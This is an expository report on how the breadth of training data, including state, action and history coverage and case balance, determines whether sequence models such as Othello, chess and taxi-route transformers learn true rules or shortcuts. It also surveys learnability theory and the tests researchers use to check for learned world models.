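# How coverage of the state space decides whether sequence models learn rules or heuristics

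## Sequence models, states, and the meaning of coverage

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. The best-known examples are large language models, whose items are fragments of text. Sequence models can also learn from the moves of a board game, the digits of a sum, the steps of a computer program or the turns of a taxi ride. Each of these sequences comes from a process with rules. A network may predict well because it has learned the rules, or because it has learned regularities that happen to hold in its training data. The two can look identical on familiar inputs, and the difference shows only on unfamiliar ones. Many researchers suspect that the breadth of the training data, usually called coverage, largely determines which of the two a network learns.

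### Next-token training

Othello is a convenient running example. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on transcripts of Othello games without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Each transcript was a string of tokens, the items that a sequence model reads and writes. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, because discs occupy the four central squares from the start.

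During training, the network takes the first few moves of a recorded game and outputs 60 probabilities that add up to one. The training program then computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the move that came next in the game. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over millions of positions.

A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 60 squares has a loss of ln 60, about 4.1. On the first move of the game, Black has four legal choices. If the recorded players chose among them at random, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one quarter, for a loss of ln 4, about 1.4. A network that reached this minimum at every position would in effect have listed the legal moves. For games between strong players, the best prediction instead puts most of its probability on good moves and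 next to none on legal blunders. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained networks on chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, and they point out that, as a result, next-token training on strong games gives a network no means of telling an illegal move from a merely bad one.

### States, transitions and rules

The state of a process is the set of facts that determines which continuations are valid. In Othello, the state consists of the discs on the board and whose turn it is. A transition is the change from one state to the next caused by a single move. Different orders of moves can lead to the same state, and therefore to the same valid continuations. The network receives only the moves, so it can use the state only if it computes the state from them.

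Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe such processes as deterministic finite automata. An automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a table that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. Forbidden moves lead to a "reject" state with no way out. They say a network recovers the automaton if, after every sequence that leads to a given state, the continuations it can produce are exactly the valid ones. Balogh and Jelasity use a weaker property, soundness, which requires only that the continuation the network produces after every valid sequence be valid, so a sound Othello network could open every game with the same move.

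A model is rule-like when its predictions follow the true transitions from every valid state, including states that never occurred in its training data. A heuristic, or shortcut, is a local or statistical regularity that predicts well on familiar data and can fail elsewhere. Both definitions concern behavior, which some researchers consider insufficient. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, observe that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They require a world model, meaning what a network has learned about the process behind its data, to appear in the network's internal activity as a simple encoding of the state. This disagreement matters less for a game like Othello, because the game has far too many move sequences for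 a complete table and a partial table fails on sequences it does not contain.

The difference between a rule and a heuristic can also be a matter of degree, since a network may follow the true transitions from most states but not from others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many networks may combine an internal representation of the state with assorted heuristics, and they cite the Othello network as an example.

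### A town with six junctions

A town with six junctions, arranged in two rows of three, shows how the choice of data can leave the rules undetermined. Seven two-way streets join neighbouring junctions, which makes 14 directed moves. The state is the driver's current junction, and the tokens are the four compass directions plus one that ends the trip. Six junctions and four directions give 24 combinations, of which 14 are valid and ten lead off the map.

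Suppose that every trip in the training data runs from the south-west corner to the north-east corner and goes only east or north. There are three such routes, because the driver can turn north in the first, second or third column. Together they use all seven eastward and northward moves and none of the seven westward and southward moves.

The shortcut "go east or north where a street allows, and stop when neither is possible" permits exactly the moves that occur in the data at every point of every trip. A model that listed all the legal moves would score worse in training, because it would give some probability to turning west or south, which never happens in the data. But if roadworks close the last street while the driver is at the middle junction of the north row, the way round is south, east, then north, and the shortcut allows no move.

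A network could follow these trips with an even cruder method that needs no map. It could count moves and treat one north and two easts as arrival. If the driver goes north, south, east and east, the count is complete, so the network ends the trip at the south-east corner, one block short of the destination.

A long random walk through the same town removes both shortcuts. In the long run the walk makes each of the 14 moves equally often, so half of its moves go west or south, and a model that rules those out is often wrong. The tally can be fixed by subtracting wests from easts and souths from norths, but that amounts to tracking the driver's position, which is the state.

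### Four meanings of coverage

It is tempting to say that the random walk simply has "more coverage", but the word covers several properties that can vary separately.

State coverage is the share of states that occur in the training data, together with how often they occur. The east-and-north trips visit all six junctions. Action coverage is the share of valid moves from each state that occur in the data. The trips' action coverage is low because they include only one of the three moves available at the north-middle junction and neither of the two at the north-east corner, where every trip ends.

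History coverage is the number of different routes to the same state. The trips reach the north-middle junction by two routes, north then east or east then north. Walks that start at the south-west corner and may turn back can also reach it by 12 four-move routes. Case balance is how evenly the data represent easy cases and the rare cases that distinguish a rule from a shortcut. In this town, case balance depends only on the share of moves that go west or south.

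| Training data | Junctions visited | Directed moves used | Routes to the north-middle junction | Moves that contradict "east or north" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three east-and-north routes | 6 of 6 | 7 of 14 | 2 | none |
| Long random walk within the four western junctions | 4 of 6 | 8 of 14 | grows with length | about half |
| One tour using every street once in each direction | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 | 3 | half |
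| 10,000 east-and-north trips plus that tour | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 | 5 at most | 7 of 30,014 |
| Long random walk through the whole town | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 | grows with length | about half |

The mixture of 10,000 trips and one tour is probably the closest of these to real data. It contains every junction and every move, so its coverage is complete if measured by counting distinct states and moves. But the shortcut is right on 99.98% of the moves, so replacing it would improve a network's predictions very little.

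Offline reinforcement learning, which trains decision-making programs on recorded behavior, has used similar counts. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures breadth as the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. This combines state coverage and action coverage into one figure, but a dataset can cover one well and the other poorly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes random behavior as giving very good coverage of actions, but only in the states that random behavior reaches. In a game where random moves lose within seconds, the later stages might never appear in the data. A fixed heuristic, by contrast, takes only one action in each state it visits.

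When training data covers few of the possible actions, a network's predictions may depend less on the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests networks trained on an expert's behavior to predict what an action will do. The test holds the state fixed, swaps in a different action and measures how much the prediction changes. This sensitivity to the action varied systematically with the expert's habits and tended to be lower where those habits were strongly biased, as one would expect if the networks partly predicted what the expert usually does. The association doesn't prove that the narrow data caused the insensitivity.

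*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest formal treatment of history coverage. Chang, Park and colleagues count the contexts in which two fragments of input have led to the same result. In the town, "north, east" and "east, north" are two such fragments, and the trips contain only one shared context for them, in which a further move east completes the journey. In the paper's experiments, one shared context was not enough for models to treat two fragments as interchangeable, although in principle it could be. Models improved late on test items with few supporting contexts, even with extensive training, and generalized much faster to items with many.

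Random data can lack case balance. For example, a carry seldom passes through many digits in sums of two random numbers. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that the deepest carry cascades occur in about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit questions. Making these cases more frequent in the training data lowered the model's loss.

### The thesis and its rivals

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), proposes that a model recovers the structure of its world as far as its data force it to. This report examines that thesis, which the textbook offers to explain why a network trained on random Othello games passed coherence tests that networks trained on championship games or sensible taxi routes failed.

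On the simplest reading, data "force" a network to learn a rule when every shortcut it could learn instead raises its training loss. The data can do this without showing every transition directly, as Gray (2026) found in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. Gray trained small networks to predict rows of binary cells that evolve by a fixed local rule, and removed all direct supervision for some entries of the rule. Wrong guesses about a hidden entry still caused errors at later steps. For one rule with 8 of its 32 entries hidden, all ten networks recovered the missing entries when they trained on several steps at once, with the error signal passing through their own intermediate predictions. None of ten did so when trained to predict a single step, which does not contain enough information to determine the hidden entries. Whether data force a network to learn a rule therefore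 depends partly on the training procedure.

The training objective is a serious alternative to coverage as an explanation of whether models learn rules. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 states and withheld 5% of the transitions, choosing ones that follow logically from the rest. In some worlds, two actions undo each other, as moving west undoes moving east. In these worlds, networks that saw each intermediate state while predicting the next one did no better than chance on the withheld transitions. Networks trained on identical paths with the intermediate states hidden from the input got at least 93% of them right. Both conditions covered exactly the same transitions. Neither objective worked in worlds where repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

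The effect also appears with less artificial data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same set of random walks through Manhattan under four objectives. They measured how often a network gave the same continuation after two different routes that shared a current location and a destination. The score ranged from 0.32 to 0.71 across the objectives, with ordinary next-token training at 0.65.

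Dataset size is the more obvious rival explanation, and the best-known comparisons do little to rule it out. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had about 112,000 championship games for training, compared with 20 million random ones, and described the contrast as one of quality against quantity. Vafa and colleagues' random walks contained about 39 times as many tokens as their shortest routes. More data of either type could plausibly help, since larger datasets made networks more robust in Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments whether or not the games were random.

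The breadth of the training data can still matter when its size is fixed. In a robotics experiment in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), two training sets shared the same 200 expert demonstrations, and each added 1,000 recorded attempts at the task. One set took its attempts from an earlier version of the robot's control program, which behaved more variedly than the final version used for the other set. The network trained on the more varied attempts predicted held-out episodes better on both tasks tested and at every distance into the future.

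The last rival explanations are model size and architecture. The taxi study varied size along with the training data, since the network chosen for the shortest routes had 89 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and the one for the random walks had 1.5 billion. Controlled experiments so far suggest that size plays a smaller role. Chang and colleagues found that the amount of data needed grows with task size at the same rate in networks of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and in a different architecture. Detkov and Thomson also tried larger models and more computation on their worlds in which actions undo one another, but networks that saw the intermediate states still failed.

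## What a training sample must contain for the rules to be learnable

Training data affect a network only through the loss, which does not depend on what the network would predict after sequences that never occur in the data. If the data come from experts, the loss also barely distinguishes illegal moves from legal moves that experts avoid.

### Sequences that never occur

Call everything that comes before a prediction its history. After any given history, the average loss has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the next item, which no model can remove. The other is a penalty for mismatch, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies after that history. The total weights each history by how often it occurs:

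loss = sum over histories of (frequency of the history) × (unpredictability + mismatch)

A history that never occurs in the data has a frequency of zero, so a model's prediction there adds nothing to the loss. Two models that agree on every history in the data therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree everywhere else. In the six-junction town, a network that tracks the driver's position and one that only tallies norths and easts can make identical predictions on all three east-and-north routes. Their losses are then equal even though the trips visit every junction, because the formula weights predictions by the frequency of each history, not each state.

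Rare histories add little more, which is why a single full tour among 10,000 trips hardly penalizes the "east or north" shortcut.

A network, however, uses the same weights to make predictions for every history, so training on familiar sequences also changes its predictions on unfamiliar ones. The effect depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and any pressure to keep the weights small. Researchers call the resulting tendency to learn some solutions rather than others the network's inductive bias. When two solutions have the same loss, this bias determines which one the network learns. This bias is how Detkov and Thomson could get opposite results from identical paths by hiding the intermediate states.

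### Bad moves and illegal moves

Suppose an Othello position has ten legal moves, and strong players always choose one of the same two, equally often. The best prediction of their move gives each of the two a probability of one half and the other 58 squares zero. Eight of those squares would be legal but bad moves, and 50 would be illegal. More games of the same kind would only confirm these probabilities, and even an unlimited number would be consistent with rules that forbid the eight bad moves.

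Real experts do sometimes blunder, so their games contain a little information about which moves are legal. Suppose one move in 10,000 from this position is a blunder, with the eight bad moves equally likely. A model that cannot tell these eight from the 50 illegal squares has to spread its small remaining probability over all 58, which raises its loss by 0.0002. If the players chose at random among the ten legal moves, the same confusion would raise the loss by 1.58, or 8,000 times as much.

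Experts also rarely reach the positions that follow a blunder, so the two gaps make each other worse. Error bounds for imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert, address the same problem.

### Learning from valid examples alone

In 1967 Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out a language from examples. A language here is any set of strings, such as the set of all legal Othello games. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. It receives strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, and every string in the language eventually appears. It never sees a string marked as invalid. After each string it names a candidate, and it gets no feedback on its guess. It identifies the language in the limit if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

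Gold proved that no learner can do this for all the regular languages, the languages of finite automata. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, review a short proof of this kind of result that uses sets of integers instead of strings. The candidates include the set of all integers and, for every starting point, the set of all integers from there upward. An adversary, meaning a worst-case supplier of examples, presents −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "everything from −1 up", since that may be the right answer. The adversary then presents −2 and continues counting upward until the learner guesses "everything from −2 up", then does the same with −3, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails on that set. If it makes them all, the examples eventually cover every integer, but the learner never settles on the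 set of all integers.

A valid example can never contradict a guess that is too large. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an even simpler case with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner that guesses "even" until an odd string appears will eventually be right. But no fixed number of examples is enough to be sure, because any number of even strings fits both candidates.

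Expert data are worse than Gold's examples in one respect, because they may omit legal moves that strong players never make. Gold guaranteed that every valid string would appear.

Random data are better than Gold's examples because they come with frequencies. If a source makes every legal move at least one time in twenty, a legal move has less than a 0.004% chance of never appearing in 200 visits to a state. A move's absence is then good evidence that it is illegal, provided the learner can recognize that all 200 visits are to the same state. Expert data have no such minimum frequency, so a move's absence from them is only weak evidence that it is illegal.

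Gold's theorem doesn't rule out learning the rules from random sequences, because it concerns a worst-case order of examples and a learner that must identify the language exactly. People have used the theorem to argue that children must be born with part of their grammar, but Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what it shows.

### Samples that are sufficient

When each example is labelled valid or invalid, a finite sample can be enough to learn the rules, provided it contains the right strings. Angluin and Fisman (2024), in *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages*, define a characteristic sample for a given language and learning algorithm as a finite labelled sample from which the algorithm returns the correct language, and still returns it if any number of other correctly labelled strings are added.

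The standard algorithm for learning ordinary automata is Oncina and García's RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference). *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* recounts that RPNI runs in polynomial time and that every regular language has a characteristic sample for RPNI whose size is polynomial in the size of the automaton.

RPNI starts from a tree with one state for each distinct prefix of the valid examples. It then goes through the states in order, shortest prefix first, and merges each one with an earlier state unless the merger would make the automaton accept a string marked invalid.

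Consider a lamp with one button as an example. Pressing the button switches the lamp on or off, and waiting changes nothing. A sequence of presses and waits is valid if a lamp that starts off is off at the end. The automaton for this lamp has two states and four transitions.

| Valid examples | Invalid examples | What RPNI returns |
|---|---|---|
| press-press; wait; press-wait-press | press | The correct automaton |
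| press-press; wait | press | Two states, but no transition for waiting while the lamp is on |
| press-press; wait; press-wait-press | none | A single state that accepts every sequence |

The invalid example in the first row, a single press, stops RPNI from merging "on" with "off", since the merged state would accept it. It also establishes that waiting leaves a lit lamp on. If waiting switched the lamp off, press-wait-press would end in the same state as a single press, even though only press-wait-press is valid.

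The second sample visits both states but misses one of the four transitions, waiting with the lamp on. Adding ten thousand more sequences without that transition would not fix the sample. The third sample shows all four transitions but still fails because nothing in it distinguishes the two states. Gold found the same problem, and more valid examples wouldn't help here either.

A sufficient sample must therefore show every transition and also contain evidence that distinguishes the states from one another. Automata theory defines two histories as leading to the same state if no continuation is valid after one and invalid after the other (Marzouk, 2020, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*).

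Ordinary data may not contain a sufficient sample, even when a small one exists. *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* proves that the requirement corresponds to a notion of teachability, so a characteristic sample is roughly what a helpful teacher would choose. Without such help, learning can be very hard. Parekh and Honavar cite Gold's later proof that finding the smallest automaton consistent with an arbitrary labelled sample is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP.

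A sequence model gets no labels showing which sequences are invalid, so it has to infer this from what is missing from its data. It also needs repeated examples where RPNI needs only one, and grammar-induction experiments have measured how much repetition it needs.

### Valid output without the full rules

A learner that cannot identify a language may still be able to produce valid strings. In the integer example, a learner can never be sure where the set begins, but it can always name an integer larger than any it has seen, and this will belong to the set.

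In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list of infinite candidate languages, there is an algorithm that, given examples from one of the languages, produces only new and valid strings from some point on. They explain that the obvious method, generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples, does not work. It can get stuck on a language that contains invalid strings as well as all the valid ones, because no valid example will ever rule that language out.

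The successful algorithm keeps a chain of candidate languages that all fit the examples so far. Each candidate is contained in the ones before it, and the algorithm generates from one far along the chain. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), the main idea of the proof is that after enough examples the true language is itself in the chain, so every later candidate is a subset of it and safe to generate from.

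The algorithm may lose breadth and end up producing strings from an ever smaller part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every successful method must lose breadth this way, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) is among the papers that took up the question.

This is close to the difference between soundness and recovering the whole automaton. A network trained on strong chess games could play legal chess indefinitely without learning which bad moves are legal. Soundness is harder than free generation because it also requires legal moves after openings the network would never play itself. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts that someone else supplies, but the guarantee still assumes that every valid string eventually appears among the examples, and expert games don't meet that condition.

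### A shortcut that fits all the data

None of these theorems describes how gradient descent arrives at one solution when several fit the data equally well. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze one such case mathematically in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. They study a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. Its attention mechanism lets each position draw information from earlier ones.

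The task is to copy one item. A few items in the vocabulary are triggers. Each sequence consists of filler, a trigger, an output item, more filler and the same trigger again. The network must then repeat the output item. If X is the trigger and the sequence is "d k f X m r c a X", the answer is "m".

One way to solve this is with an induction head, a circuit that finds the earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever followed it. This works wherever the first trigger appears. The other way is a positional shortcut, which is to copy the middle item. The shortcut gets every training sequence right because the two stretches of filler always have the same length in training. For example, with three filler items in each stretch, the second trigger is item 9 and the answer is item 5.

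The test sequences have stretches of unequal length. In "d X m k f r c a X" the answer is still "m", but the middle item is "f".

Before training, the network attends equally to all T items in a sequence, giving each a weight of 1/T. The first training step strengthens two kinds of link. A positional link, such as the one from item 9 to item 5, is a shortcut that only sequences with one particular filler length strengthen. The link to the item after an earlier trigger implements the rule, and all sequences strengthen it. Varied filler lengths therefore divide the shortcut's signal among many positions, while the rule's signal stays concentrated in one link.

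Kawata and colleagues compare the two signals with what they call the max-sum ratio. If q(g) is the share of training sequences with filler length g, the ratio is

R = largest value of q(g)/g ÷ sum of q(g)/g over all lengths

The division by g reflects the 1/T weighting, since T grows roughly in proportion to g. A small ratio means the strongest positional link is weak compared with the combined signal for the rule.

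The threshold for R also scales as one over the number of triggers, because the rule needs a separate link for each trigger, which divides its signal among them, while the same positional links work for every trigger. The trained network solves every test sequence, whatever the two lengths, when R is below a certain constant divided by the number of triggers, and fails on some sequences when R is above a second constant divided by that number. The theorem doesn't give the values of the constants.

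| Filler lengths in the training data | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 only | 1 |
| 10 to 19, equally often | 0.14 |
| 10 to 19, but 90% of sequences have length 10 | 0.93 |
| 10 to 29, equally often | 0.09 |
| 1 to 10, equally often | 0.34 |
| 1 to 10, each in proportion to its length | 0.10 |

The second and third rows contain the same ten lengths, so counting distinct lengths would not distinguish them. But the shortcut is almost as strong in the unbalanced data as it is in data with a single length.

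Short fillers are also a problem because they create strong positional links. To bring the ratio below 0.1 with equally frequent lengths, a range that starts at 1 has to extend to 12,367, while a range that starts at 10 only has to extend to 26. The last row shows the distribution that Kawata and colleagues prove requires the least computation for ten triggers, if the ratio must be at most 0.1 and the computation for a sequence grows with the square of its length.

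None of the training sets in the table contains a sequence with unequal fillers, so they cover none of the test cases, and the shortcut is right on every training sequence. The network still learns the rule when the data are varied enough, which the simplest reading of the coverage thesis would not predict. The variety has to weaken the shortcut during learning. Adding triggers also makes the data more diverse, but it makes the rule harder to learn.

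Kawata and colleagues checked the theory on networks trained with 8,192 examples. Accuracy on unequal fillers tended to rise as the range of lengths widened, and more triggers required a wider range. Many errors were ones the theory predicts, such as copying the middle item.

The proof covers a one-layer network whose two weight matrices each get a single large gradient step. The network's input also includes the previous item at every position, which an ordinary transformer would need another layer to work out. The theorem therefore shows which mechanism is stronger at the very start of training, but not whether it remains stronger after thousands of steps. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, though with a less sharp transition. It seems reasonable to expect the same trend in other networks that represent position similarly. The ratio is specific to this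 task, and nobody has worked out its equivalent for chess or street maps.

### How many tasks are enough

Research on in-context learning has found that longer training can change the outcome. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The input gave up to 16 points with their values, which the network could use to work out the hidden numbers and predict the next value.

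The training data contained a fixed set of tasks, with new points every time. A network could memorize these tasks, find the one that best fitted the examples, and use it to answer. Or it could learn ridge regression, a general method that also works for tasks outside the set. Memorizing gives the lowest possible training loss, so if training loss alone determined what networks learn, every network would memorize.

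With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like memorizers and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards the general method. Raventós and colleagues then varied the number of sequences per task while keeping the set of tasks fixed, which separates the size of the data from its breadth. More sequences per task made the networks worse at new tasks below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and better above it. The threshold only about doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially, so the networks evidently did not need to see a fixed share of that space.

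Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the general method. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues dispute this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They measured the distance to both the memorizing method and the general one. In networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks, both distances shrank, but the distance to the memorizing method appeared to shrink faster, which would not show up if only the distance to the general method were measured.

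They explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing predicts the training data better, and this advantage accumulates during training. But memorizing is also more complex, and becomes more so with each added task. Networks therefore favor the simpler general method early in training and can switch to memorizing later. A formula based on this idea, with only three fitted parameters, predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression. It also predicts that the time until the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues suspect that with enough training the switch would happen at every level of diversity they tested, but this is an extrapolation. Their formula allows the time until the switch to become infinite when the two methods give nearly the same predictions.

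Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internals of the networks and found evidence for two thresholds. Their tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer learned either an induction head, which estimates the transitions from the input sequence, or a way to identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's transitions.

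The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, depends on whether the network forms the induction head before it memorizes the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. Near the threshold, networks that differ only in their random starting weights either form the induction head early or don't form it at all within 50,000 steps. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold.

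The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to reflect the network's limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, a network first generalizes and later switches to memorizing. Above the upper threshold, it cannot store the chains well enough for memorizing to outperform generalizing, so it should keep generalizing indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how the delay before memorization grows as chains are added, and a second method gave about 5,000.

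If this account also holds for regression, both sides of the dispute are right about part of the range, because networks would eventually memorize at moderate diversity but never at high diversity. Larger networks would need more varied data to keep using the general method, because they can store more. Earlier results mostly fit this prediction. Wider networks memorized more in Wurgaft and colleagues' tests, and enlarging a small network raised the threshold in the regression experiments, although widening the standard one had no effect.

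## How researchers test whether a model has learned the rules

Training loss alone cannot show whether a network has learned the rules, so researchers use other tests. The seven kinds below are ordered only roughly from lenient to strict, because some tests look at behavior and others at what happens inside the network. A network can do well on a strict test of one sort and still fail an easier one of the other.

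### Valid next moves

The simplest test gives the network sequences from outside its training data and counts how often its top prediction is a valid next step. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the whole automaton if, after every valid sequence, it gives some probability to each valid next token and none to the others. But a network can come very close to this standard without encoding any information about the state.

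Their example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. The only rule is that a full column takes no more discs, so the state is the number of discs in each column. A model could give every column a probability of one seventh regardless of the board. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, it can have any of 1,001 heights, and only one of these makes it full. The share of possible boards with no full column is therefore (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, and on those boards every move the model predicts is legal.

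The test also doesn't cover legal moves that the network never ranks first. Small error rates add up over a game, too. If 99.9% of a network's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it will still make at least one illegal move in about one in ten games of 100 moves.

Alternatively, researchers can require a model to output the state itself. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark that requires a network to reconstruct the exact position from a list of legal moves, including lists from games whose moves were chosen uniformly at random. A network trained only to predict moves does not output the board, so researchers have to look for a representation of the board inside the network.

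### Probes for the current state

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact, such as the board position, from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers train the probe on sequences whose state they know and test it on others. Balogh and Jelasity's chess probes give each square one of 13 labels, which cover the six types of piece for each side and the empty square. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the state in an easily readable form.

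A simple function may be able to read a representation from a network's activations because the input already contains it in that form. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. The number of discs in a Connect-4 column fails this condition because it equals the number of times that column appears in the list of moves. A network could encode these counts and still guess moves at random.

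Running the same kind of probe on an untrained network gives a baseline. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the taxi network that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks. A linear readout predicted the latitude of intersections with an R² of 0.99, but the same readout reached 0.53 on a network with random weights.

Overall accuracy can also overstate how well a probe works. In one of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, the probe was right on 84% of all squares, but on only 60% of the squares that held a piece or that the probe labelled as holding one. The first figure is higher because it also counts the empty squares that the probe correctly labelled as empty.

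A more serious problem is that the network may not use the information a probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work in which probes accurately detected properties that the network did not need for its task. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting features that only the probe used changed a model's output much less than deleting features that both the probe and the model used.

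Balogh and Jelasity found signs of the same problem in chess. They chose White's moves to confuse the probe. This raised the probe's error rate but was a poor way to make the network play illegal moves. When networks trained on at least eight million games predicted an illegal move under this attack, the move was also illegal on the board decoded by the probe at least four times in five. The last layer evidently contained more accurate information about the position than the network's choice of move reflected. The probes read only that layer, though, so earlier layers could still have used the board.

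### Editing the represented state

An intervention tests use directly. The researcher changes the state that the activations represent and checks whether the output changes to match.

Beckmann and colleagues call their version teleportation. They computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the network's activations over many visits to it. Then, in rides that were one move from the destination, they subtracted the vector for the driver's real position and added the vector for another intersection, from which the destination was also one move away but in a different direction. If the network relies on this representation, it should output the turn that would be correct from the second intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with vectors for random intersections.

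A network could get part of this test right with a cruder representation that ignores the destination. The vectors also encode which turns are legal at each intersection, and at least half of the intersections have at most two exits. The legal turns alone might therefore be enough about half the time, which is well short of 93%.

Passing this test shows that the represented state affects the output in the situations tested, but not that the network will work out the correct state on an unfamiliar route. The same taxi network still makes illegal turns, which Beckmann and colleagues attribute mainly to losing track of the driver's position on long rides with a distant destination.

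### Comparing continuations

Suppose two Connect-4 boards are identical except that the first column has room for five more discs on one and three on the other. The same next moves are legal on both boards. Three more discs in the first column are also legal on both, but a fourth is legal only on the board with room for five.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that any two different states of an automaton with no redundant states have a continuation that distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode boundary between two states as the set of continuations that stay valid from both states until the last step, which is valid only from the first state. In the example, the boundary contains the sequence of four drops in the first column, and longer sequences with drops in other columns in between.

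The boundary can be many moves away. If the first column has room for 401 discs on one board and 400 on the other, no continuation shorter than 401 moves can distinguish the boards. For a much smaller pair of boards, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that fail to distinguish the two, although the right sequence of four moves would distinguish them.

Their tests compare the true boundary with the one implied by the network. Let V(q) be the set of continuations that are valid from state q, and A(s) the set that the network accepts after history s. Networks give almost every token a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if each of its tokens has a probability above 0.01. Suppose the histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the states q₁ and q₂. B is the true boundary between the states. M is the network's boundary, meaning the shortest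 continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

distinction recall = |B ∩ (A(s₁) − A(s₂))| ÷ |B|

distinction precision = |M ∩ (V(q₁) − V(q₂))| ÷ |M|

The bars denote the number of members in a set, and the minus sign removes the second set's members from the first. Distinction recall is the share of real differences between two states that the network reproduces. Distinction precision is the share of the differences produced by the network that are real.

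Compression precision uses two histories that lead to the same state. There are no real differences in that case, so a pair scores 1 if M is empty and 0 otherwise. The final scores are averages over many pairs.

The blind Connect-4 guesser accepts every continuation after every history, so it scores perfectly on compression and zero on distinction recall. This is why researchers need both measures.

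Computing the full sets is impractical, so Vafa and colleagues sample them. For compression, they generate 30 continuations after one history and check them after the other, and the pair fails if any token is rejected. Under this rule, a network that errs independently once in 2,000 checks would fail about half of all pairs, because 30 continuations of 50 moves require 1,500 checks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) instead defines compression precision as the fraction of continuations that pass, and the same network would score about 0.98. Scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable across papers.

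The probability cutoff matters as well. Balogh and Jelasity criticize it as ad hoc, and Vafa and colleagues' own checks on the random-walk taxi network show how much depends on it:

| Cutoff | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A low cutoff makes the network accept almost anything, like the Connect-4 guesser. No cutoff in the table, except perhaps 0.0001, gives high scores on both measures. The conclusion that the network falls short therefore doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff, though the size of the shortfall varies with the cutoff chosen.

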